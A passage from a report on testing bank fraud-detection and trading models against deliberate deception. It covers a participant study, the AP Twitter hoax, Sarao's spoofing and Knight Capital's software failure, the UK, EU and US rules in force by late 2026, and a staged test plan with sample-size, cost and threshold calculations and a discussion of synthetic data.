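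The participants had much weaker motives than criminals do. By the study's cost estimates, an average participant who responded perfectly to the ordinary income rule would have earned about 5 cents more, and the effort would have offset half of that gain. Rules for other characteristics must have offered more, since the researchers forecast much larger effects for them, but no participant could earn more than about $10 in a week.

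The participants also acted alone, over a few weeks, with their own phones. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards could run many trials at once and needed to find only one weakness. The robust method reduces the average error across a population, but a few people who are very good at cheating can cause most of a bank's losses. A $4 error also counts the same whether the app pays someone too much or too little, while a lender loses far more by lending to a thief than by offering an honest customer slightly less.

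The experiment was a harsher test than ordinary card fraud, though, because participants saw the exact formula and could change their behaviour without risking a lost card or a prison sentence. The study gives good evidence that training on measured responses can improve a simple rule when real people try to beat it. It gives much weaker evidence about how large the benefit would be against professionals, or about models with hundreds of features.

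### Three incidents in financial markets

Real incidents involve attackers and losses that no experimenter could arrange. But investigators reconstruct them afterwards and cannot rerun them with a different defence. The three cases below are well known because they were dramatic, so they are not evidence of how often such incidents happen.

On 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported that there had been explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. News outlets put the temporary fall in share values at $136 billion. In charges made public in 2016, the US Justice Department accused members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syria's government, of taking over the AP's account.

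This was deception, and the hackers could affect a trading model's input without access to the model. The charges deal with the hacking and do not establish how much of the selling came from programs that read news. A firm could have tested its own program beforehand by inserting a false story into a replay. The message came from the agency's real account, so checking the source would not have been enough. The test would have had to include a second source that did not confirm the story, and measure how much the program sold before the lack of confirmation made it stop.

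Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 futures from his parents' house. According to a 2015 complaint by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), he used a program that placed several very large sell orders at different prices, a few steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. On 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", the orders were worth up to about $200 million, and the program changed them about 19,000 times. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

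Sarao's orders were clearly deceptive, but it is unclear how much they contributed to the crash. A 2010 joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) emphasised a different cause, one large investor's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Sarao's orders may have worsened a fragile market without being the main reason it fell.

A pre-release test could have shown a trading firm whether its model relied on such orders. The test by Goldblum and colleagues would have missed part of the method, because its simulated attacker left orders in place until a recorded trade reached them. A more realistic test would let the attacker move and cancel orders in response to the price. The tester could then check whether the model does better when it ignores large orders that keep moving away from the market.

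Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through a software installation error that involved no deception. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes how a technician forgot to copy new software to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges, and nobody checked. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. While handling 212 customer orders, the servers sent millions of orders to the market, and Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes.

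Knight's staff then made the problem worse. Suspecting the new software, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so the old function began to run on those as well. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages to serve as alerts.

Comparing the software on the eight servers would have revealed the mistake, as would testing all the servers together to check that the number of shares sent out matched the number customers had ordered. A cap on orders during a limited release would have reduced the loss even if nobody understood the cause. Installing an adversarial defence is also a software release, and Knight's loss shows why a bank, which may need to remove the defence in a hurry, should also test the return to the old system.

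### What supervisors and the law require at the end of 2026

No major rule in the UK, the EU or the US specifically requires a firm to test its fraud or trading models against adversarial examples. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its strictest duties do not cover ordinary fraud detection or trading.

| Rule or scheme | What it covers | Testing | Tests against adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
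| UK AI Live Testing | AI systems of selected firms | Voluntary, with the regulator's support | Not required |
| EU RTS 6 | Trading algorithms | Before release, and yearly stress tests | Not required |
| EU DORA | Important computer systems of financial firms | Simulated attacks on live systems | Possible, but not specified |
| US model-risk guidance | Banks' models, except generative and agentic AI | Not enforceable | Not required |
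| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI, including credit scoring | Resilience to attacks, with measures "where appropriate" | Implied for credit scoring, not for fraud detection |

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing, in which selected firms try out AI applications with help from the regulator and Advai, a company that tests AI systems. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. The first included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, which began testing in April 2026. Their applications include payments made by AI agents and the detection of money laundering. The FCA did not mention card fraud or tests against deliberate deception in the announcement.

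Testing was due to finish by the end of 2026, with an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027, so the scheme has not yet produced results that a bank could use to choose a defence. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a paper on good and poor practice that draws partly on the scheme. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the paper's examples as help in applying existing rules. This fits the FCA's stated policy of relying on those rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

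The EU's RTS 6 (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589) requires investment firms to test a trading algorithm before they use it or change it substantially. The firm must make sure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Article 8 also requires a form of limited release, in which the firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments traded, the value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues.

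RTS 6 requires a firm to run its systems once a year with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests would show whether a slow defence can keep up. The limits in Article 8 address the kind of failure that ruined Knight, and firms must also monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation. But RTS 6 is mainly meant to protect the market from a firm's algorithm, so a firm could meet these requirements without testing whether somebody else's false orders deceive its model.

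The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by their supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Hired testers imitate real attackers and try to break into the live systems behind the firm's important functions. The detailed rules of 2025 require the active attack to last at least 12 weeks, much longer than most research experiments.

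DORA does not mention adversarial examples. Its penetration testers might steal a fraud model or alter the customer records from which the bank computes features, and either would usefully test what happens after a break-in. But a thief who pays with a stolen card doesn't need to break into the bank, so a firm could pass a penetration test without learning whether its fraud model accepts payments chosen to evade it. Supervisors and firms could include such payments in the test scenario if they consider them a realistic threat.

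In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, its 2011 guidance on model risk, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve made the change jointly with two other banking regulators. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew their 2021 statement on models used to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.

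The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, so it cannot require any of them to run an adversarial test. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one regulator as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance covers conventional machine learning, including tree models for fraud detection. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that it excludes generative and agentic AI. Language models that trade on the news are therefore not covered, nor are customer-service agents like those in Pai and Xian's test.

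Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address data poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 9 separately requires testing before a high-risk system goes on the market. A provider would struggle to show that it had met both duties without running attacks on its system.

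The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It does not list trading algorithms. The duty would therefore apply to a model that decides who gets a personal loan, such as those researchers train on the Lending Club data, but not to one that only blocks stolen cards. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the credit-scoring duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

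## Designing a test closer to live conditions

Suppose a bank's card-fraud model scores a million payments a month, of which 1,700 (0.17%) are fraudulent. In a first laboratory test, the model caught 80% of ordinary frauds but only 50% of frauds altered to get past it. A version with adversarial training caught 76% of the ordinary frauds and 70% of the altered ones. The bank must decide whether to switch to the adversarially trained version.

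The table lists seven stages of testing for this hypothetical bank. The early stages cost the least and put no customers at risk. The pass conditions are only examples. A bank should write down its own before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets.

| Stage | Question | Data | Pass condition | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written threat model | Who attacks, and what can they see, change and afford? | A year of investigators' case files | Investigators can match 90% of the cases to a listed attacker | Methods nobody has used yet |
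| Valid attacks on raw fields | Does the defence stop altered payments that a thief could really make? | At least 400 past frauds, with each card's history | Recall under attack rises by 15 points or more, and ordinary recall falls by 5 at most | The attacks are fixed and time stands still |
| Time-ordered replay | Does the benefit last when labels and new models arrive late? | A year of payments, with the date each label arrived | Lower total losses than the old model, and more frauds caught that use new methods | The recorded thieves were reacting to the old model |
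| Adaptive opponent | Can somebody who learns from refusals get past it? | Simulated cards and a separate attacking team | Fewer than one successful fraud for every two cards lost | The team may be less inventive than real thieves |
| Load test | Does the system answer in time on the busiest day? | Recorded peak traffic at double speed, with retries | 99.9% of answers within the bank's own limit | Faults in other firms' systems |
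| Shadow run | Does the model get the right inputs in live use? | A month of live payments | Scores match a later replay, and investigators can handle the alerts | Thieves never feel its decisions |
| Limited release | What happens when its decisions count? | A random 5% of cards, then 20% | Losses and complaints stay within set limits, and the return to the old model works | Thieves may move to other cards |

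### Running the stages

Vassilev and colleagues list the powers an attacker may have, which the bank can use to write its threat model. An attacker might control the training data, the training labels, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it scores, or might only be able to submit queries. A card thief controls some inputs and risks losing a card with each query. A dishonest employee might copy the source code. The bank needs to describe these attackers separately, because a defence that stops the thief may not stop the employee.

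In attacks on raw fields, the tester changes only what the thief controls, recomputes the engineered features and applies the rules for valid records during the search, as in FraudBench's strictest test. The tester should also make random changes of the same size for comparison.

The replay depends on records that many banks may not keep. The tester needs the date each label arrived and the value of each feature at the moment of scoring. A bank that stores only the latest values would have to start logging these records and wait a year. The replay should separately count frauds that use new methods, because a defence matters most against them during a long wait for updates, such as the 38 days at BGL BNP Paribas.

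Maniscalchi's *FraudBench* (2023), a master's thesis from Milan, provides a useful design for the adaptive stage. It shares only its name with the other two benchmarks. Maniscalchi used 18 weeks of transfers from an Italian bank, training 42 detectors on the first six weeks and adding artificial frauds to the other twelve. In one scenario, the attacker looked for the best-performing detector and sent the kinds of fraud to which it was most vulnerable. In this scenario, a majority vote of the detectors lost about €20.5 million, more than the average single detector. A vote that gave more weight to detectors with good recent records lost about €5.1 million.

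The majority vote probably failed because only 12 of the 42 detectors had trained on any given type of fraud. The weighted vote relies on each detector's recent accuracy, so labels that arrive ten days late would weaken it. A bank that tested an ensemble only against a fixed mix of frauds would notice neither problem.

The load test should include deliberately slow inputs as well as heavy traffic. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, in which anyone able to submit queries can try to exhaust a system's resources. In a payment system, the slow inputs might be transactions on cards with very long histories, and the tester can measure what happens when many of them arrive together.

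In the limited release, 5% of cards would produce about 85 frauds a month, so the bank would need nearly five months to see 400. With 20% of cards it would need five weeks. The bank can therefore use the smaller release to check for serious faults, but it needs the larger one to measure the defence's benefit. If a new kind of fraud is causing heavy losses, the bank may not want to wait. The Federal Reserve accepts in its guidance that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

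A defence that fails a stage goes back to its developers, and the revised version needs to be tested on fresh data so that the developers don't fit it to the same 400 frauds.

### How many frauds a test needs

The 95% margin of error for recall is roughly

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the recall and $n$ the number of frauds in the test. At 80% recall, ten frauds give a margin of 25 percentage points. The formula is crude for such a small sample, since it allows a recall of 105%. With 400 frauds the margin is 4 points. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, a random sample needs about 235,000 payments to contain 400 frauds, roughly a week of the hypothetical bank's traffic.

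A margin of 4 points on each model isn't enough to tell whether one is 4 points better than the other. If the bank tested the two models on separate sets of 400 frauds, the margin on the difference would be 5.7 points. Testing both on the same frauds is much more efficient, because only the frauds on which they disagree affect the difference. If the old model alone catches 24 of the 400 and the new one alone catches 8, the old model is 4 points better, with a margin of 2.7 points.

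These calculations treat each fraud as independent, but frauds by the same gang are not. If the 400 frauds came from 100 stolen cards, and the model either caught or missed all the frauds on a card, the test would be only as precise as one with 100 independent frauds, and the margin would be almost 8 points. A single week's frauds may also come from only a few gangs. It would be better to draw the 400 frauds from several months and calculate the margin by resampling whole cards, or whole gangs where investigators have identified them.

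### When the defence pays

Let $a$ be the share of frauds that thieves adapt to get past the model. The defended model catches more frauds overall if

$$0.76(1-a) + 0.70a > 0.80(1-a) + 0.50a$$

which means that $a$ must be more than 0.04/0.24, or one sixth. If 10% of frauds are adaptive, the defence lowers overall recall from 77.0% to 75.4%. If 30% are, it raises recall from 71.0% to 74.2%.

The bank can estimate the share from its case files by counting frauds in which the thief changed something after a refusal. Even a good sample may not show whether the share is above or below one sixth. If 80 of 400 frauds were adaptive, the estimate would be 20% with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, a range that includes one sixth. The count would also miss thieves who adapted before their first attempt. The share can also change quickly, for example if somebody leaks the model.

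Counting money instead of frauds can move the break-even point considerably. Suppose an ordinary fraud takes €100 and an adaptive one takes €50, because asking for less is one way to avoid detection. To reach the break-even point, adaptive frauds must then account for one sixth of the money taken, which means they must make up 29% of all frauds.

False alarms also affect how common adaptive fraud must be for the defence to save money. Suppose, as before, that every missed fraud costs the bank €100 and every false alarm €5, and that the defence raises the false positive rate from 0.30% to 0.35%. The bank then gets about 500 more false alarms a month, which cost it about €2,500, as much as 25 missed frauds. With this added cost, the defence saves money only if more than 23% of frauds are adaptive. At 30%, it would save the bank about €2,900 a month, before any spending on computers and staff.

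Limited review capacity could erase even this small gain. With 30% adaptive frauds, the old model raises about 4,200 alerts a month and the defended model about 4,750. If investigators can check only 4,500, about 250 of the defended model's alerts go unchecked and the payments go through. If those alerts were typical, they would include about 68 frauds worth €6,800. The bank would lose less if investigators skipped the lowest-scoring alerts, but it should avoid the problem by comparing the models with both set to raise 4,500 alerts a month.

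### Setting the threshold

A bank with enough investigators should stop a payment when the expected loss from accepting it is greater than the expected loss from refusing it. If $p$ is the probability of fraud, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed fraud and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm, this means $p\,c_{FN} > (1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and the threshold is

$$\tau^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If a false alarm costs €5 and a missed fraud costs €100, the bank should stop any payment with a fraud probability above 4.8%. Baviskar's printed formula has the cost of a missed fraud in the numerator instead of the cost of a false alarm, which would give a threshold of 95.2%. A bank using that threshold would accept a payment with a 50% chance of fraud, at an expected loss of €50, when refusing it would have an expected loss of €2.50. The mistake probably didn't affect Baviskar's results, because the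 software tries many thresholds and picks the cheapest.

Baviskar also reports that the cheapest threshold rose under attack. A bank can't use that information, since it doesn't know beforehand which payments an attacker will alter. The tester should therefore choose the threshold on earlier, ordinary data and keep it fixed when the attack begins.

A single threshold is itself a simplification. In an example in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraud, loses $20 by refusing a genuine payment, loses the whole amount if it accepts a fraud, and earns 2% on a genuine payment. For an amount $x$, those figures give a threshold of

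$$\tau^*(x) = \frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}$$

The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above 3.8%, but a $50 payment only if it is above 23%. A thief who asks for less money gets a lower fraud score and also faces a more lenient threshold. A test that applies one threshold to every payment would miss the second advantage.

The formulas also assume that the model's probabilities are right. Developers often train fraud models on data with far more fraud than live traffic contains, and adversarial training adds to the imbalance if it adds attacked frauds without removing the originals. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

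$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability, $b$ the share of fraud in its training data, $b'$ the share in live traffic and $p'$ the corrected probability. If half the training data was fraudulent and 0.17% of live payments are, a score of 0.9 is corrected to a fraud probability of only 1.5%. With a threshold of 4.8%, the bank should accept that payment. A tester who skips the correction may blame the defence for many false alarms caused by the mix of training data.

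### Finding the cause of a failure

If the defended model does well in the laboratory but badly in the full replay, the bank needs to know why. It should first change one condition at a time, then test combinations, because two conditions together can reduce performance more than their separate effects suggest. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Conditions | Recall of the defended model |
|---|---|
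| Immediate labels and updates, thief keeps one method | 76% |
| Delayed labels and updates, thief keeps one method | 73% |
| Immediate labels and updates, thief changes method | 70% |
| Delayed labels and updates, thief changes method | 55% |

The delays alone reduce recall by 3 points, and the changes of method alone reduce it by 6. With both, recall is 55%, which is 12 points lower than if the two effects added up, because a model that gets its updates late never learns a method while the thief is still using it. A bank that tested each condition separately would conclude that neither was serious.

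With four conditions (drift, delays, an adaptive thief and peak load), there are 16 combinations, and testing them all for both models may take too long. A shorter plan, with ten runs per model, is to run the laboratory test, add each condition to it alone, then run the full test and remove each condition from it alone. If adding delays to the laboratory test lowers recall by 3 points but removing them from the full test raises it by 18, the delays must be interacting with another condition, and the tester can look for the pair responsible. Both models should face the same payments in every run, and the tester should train each model several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

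The public Bank Account Fraud suite, introduced in *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal et al., 2022), already allows a controlled comparison of this kind. It contains six synthetic datasets of applications to open a bank account. In one dataset, fraud is about five times as common in one age group as in the other throughout. Another is very similar, but the difference disappears in the last two months, which serve as the test period. Jesus and colleagues trained 100 tree models on each, and performance was worse on the second. The models that did best on the suite's basic dataset were not always the best on the versions that changed over time, so a bank that chose its model using static data could choose the wrong one.

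### What changes for a trading model

A trading firm can use the same stages, but its attacker places orders, posts false news or tampers with a price feed. The valid changes are orders that the exchange would accept, and the attacker's budget has to include the risk that those orders are filled. The firm can test forecasts on recorded market data, but it needs simulated markets to test against an opponent that adapts.

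Labels are hardly a problem for a ten-second forecast, which can be checked ten seconds later. Sample size is harder to judge. A model that makes a forecast every hundredth of a second makes 2.34 million in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, but each forecast period overlaps with about a thousand later ones, so the day contains only about 2,340 separate periods. For a model near 33% accuracy, the level expected from guessing among three outcomes, that gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

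Profit is a poor pass condition for a live trial. If the daily difference in return between two versions of a strategy has a standard deviation of one percentage point, detecting an average advantage of 0.05 percentage points a day would take about 1,500 trading days, or six years. The firm can learn much more from simulations that run both versions through the same market with the attack, without it, and with harmless changes as a control.

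The rules for trading algorithms already require parts of this programme. The UK version of RTS 6, published in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires firms to test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading and to check that they work with the exchange's own systems. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and must have software that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated staff member turns it back on. A test of a defence should include these controls, because an attacker might profit from triggering the shutdown of a competitor's strategy even if its model's forecasts remain accurate.

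### A one-page report

The template below should take up one page per stage. The example entries are for the hypothetical bank's test of valid attacks on raw fields.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The choice that the test informs | Whether to switch to the adversarially trained model |
| System | Versions of the model, rules and fallback tested | Model and rules, without the fallback |
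| Attacker | Goal, knowledge, changeable fields and budget | Card thief who can change the amount, time and shop |
| Data | Source, dates, frauds, cards and share of artificial records | Bank's own records, January to June; 400 frauds on 290 cards; none artificial |
| Delays | Labelling and deployment delay | Not included |
| Threshold | How and when the tester set it | On the previous year's data, before the attack |
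| Ordinary frauds | Recall of both models, with the margin on the difference | 80% and 76%; difference 4 ± 2.7 points |
| Altered frauds | The same, under attack | 50% and 70%; difference 20 ± 5 points |
| Random changes | The same, with changes of equal size | 78% and 75% |
| Validity | Share of altered records that are valid, and number of valid successes | 100%; 120 against the old model, 24 against the new |
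| False alarms | Rate for both models, overall and by customer group | 0.30% and 0.35%; highest among over-50s |
| Speed | 99th percentile at a stated load | Not measured |
| Money | Costs assumed, and adaptive share at which the defence pays | €100 and €5; 23% |
| Search | Versions of the defence tried, and training runs for each | Three versions, five runs |
| Independence | Who ran the attack, and when they fixed the pass conditions | Separate team; two weeks before the test |
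| Not tested | Conditions left out | Drift, delays, load, thieves who learn |

Several entries follow published advice. Besides PR-AUC and feasible flips, Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting the share of altered records that are valid and the share of changed decisions that come from valid records. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together and plotting one against the other. On that plot, each of the bank's two models would be better on one measure. The bank can use the plot to rule out a third model that is worse on both, but it still has to use costs and the adaptive share to choose between the other two.

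The line for customer groups is there because a defence can raise more false alarms for some groups than for others. The best-performing models on the basic version of the Bank Account Fraud data were more than three times as likely to flag honest applicants over 50 as honest younger applicants.

### Realism against reproducibility

The more closely a test resembles live use, the fewer people can repeat it. A bank can't publish its customers' payments, and a full account of which alterations got past its model would help thieves. Maniscalchi's thesis partly solves this by using open software while keeping the bank's data private. Another bank can repeat the procedure on its own records, but nobody outside the original bank can check the original figures.

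Synthetic data is the usual substitute for real records. Jesus and colleagues made the Bank Account Fraud suite from a real bank's online account applications. They reduced the data to thirty features, added random noise to protect applicants' privacy and trained CTGAN, a generative network, on the result. Each of the six datasets has a million applications over eight months, with monthly fraud rates of roughly 0.85% to 1.5%. The last two months contain at least 1,600 frauds, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about 2 percentage points. The fields have meaningful names, so a tester can write a mutability mask marking which ones an attacker could change, which is impossible with the 2013 card data.

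The suite is a good choice for testing a defence under drift, but it can't replace card payment data. Its usual measure is recall at a false positive rate of 5%, which *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes as a common limit for banks screening new accounts. On a million card payments a month, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms. The data records only the month of each application, so a tester can't reproduce a ten-day wait for labels. It also includes ready-made totals, such as the number of applications from a postcode, without the history needed to recompute them after an attack. Jesus and colleagues warn against putting models trained on the data straight into live fraud detection.

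A more basic weakness of synthetic payment records is that they can fail to reproduce the behavioural patterns found in real fraud data. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, tested four generators, including CTGAN, on patterns such as bursts of payments, card use frequent enough to trigger a rule, and groups of accounts that share a device. For each pattern, Sajja measured how far the synthetic data was from the real data, then divided by the distance between two random halves of the real data. A perfect generator would score about 1. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the four scored between 24 and 39. On another dataset, used to test device sharing, three scored between 82 and 100 and the fourth scored 17.

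Those three generators produce each row independently, and Sajja proves that such a method can't reproduce the links between accounts in a fraud ring, however much data it learns from. The exact scores are less informative because they depend partly on the size of the dataset. Two halves of a larger dataset resemble each other more closely, so the same generator would score worse. A score of 39 also doesn't mean that a fraud model trained on the generated data would be 39 times worse.

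The usual check on synthetic data, which is to train a model on the synthetic records and test it on real ones, doesn't catch the problem. CTGAN did fairly well on this check, with an AUC of 0.798 against 0.903 for real training data, but it had the worst score of all on shared devices. A tester who used CTGAN's data for an adaptive attack would lose the quick retries that seem typical of thieves avoiding controls.

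Hand-written simulators keep such patterns because their programmers include them. PaySim simulates mobile payments, and BankSim simulates card payments based on summary statistics from a Spanish bank. *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (2026) lists 7,200 frauds in BankSim, 1.21% of the payments, which is about seven times the rate at the hypothetical bank. Simulated thieves use only the methods the programmers thought of, so these datasets are better for finding mistakes in a test's design than for estimating how well a defence will work.

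A closed test server would let outside researchers run tests on real data without the bank releasing it. They would submit an attack or a defended model, the bank would run it, and the server would return only totals, because scores for individual payments would let them train a copy of the bank's model. The bank would also have to limit the number of submissions and hold back some records for a final test, since the attackers in Zaytsev and colleagues' competition overfitted to the public leaderboard.

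Outside evaluators can see more than a server reveals, and have more reason than a defence's designers to try hard to break it. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. An internal team could meet that description, but an outside team is more convincing if the bank agrees in advance to publish the completed template whatever the result, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

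In the live stages, the bank should set a maximum loss at which the trial stops automatically, refund fraud victims at once and give wrongly refused customers a quick way to complete their payments. It could also issue cards to hired testers who, with the shops' agreement, would try to get unusual purchases past the live system. No customer could lose money this way, and the testers would face the real rules, delays and investigators. But new cards have no spending history, so the testers would first need to use them normally for several months.
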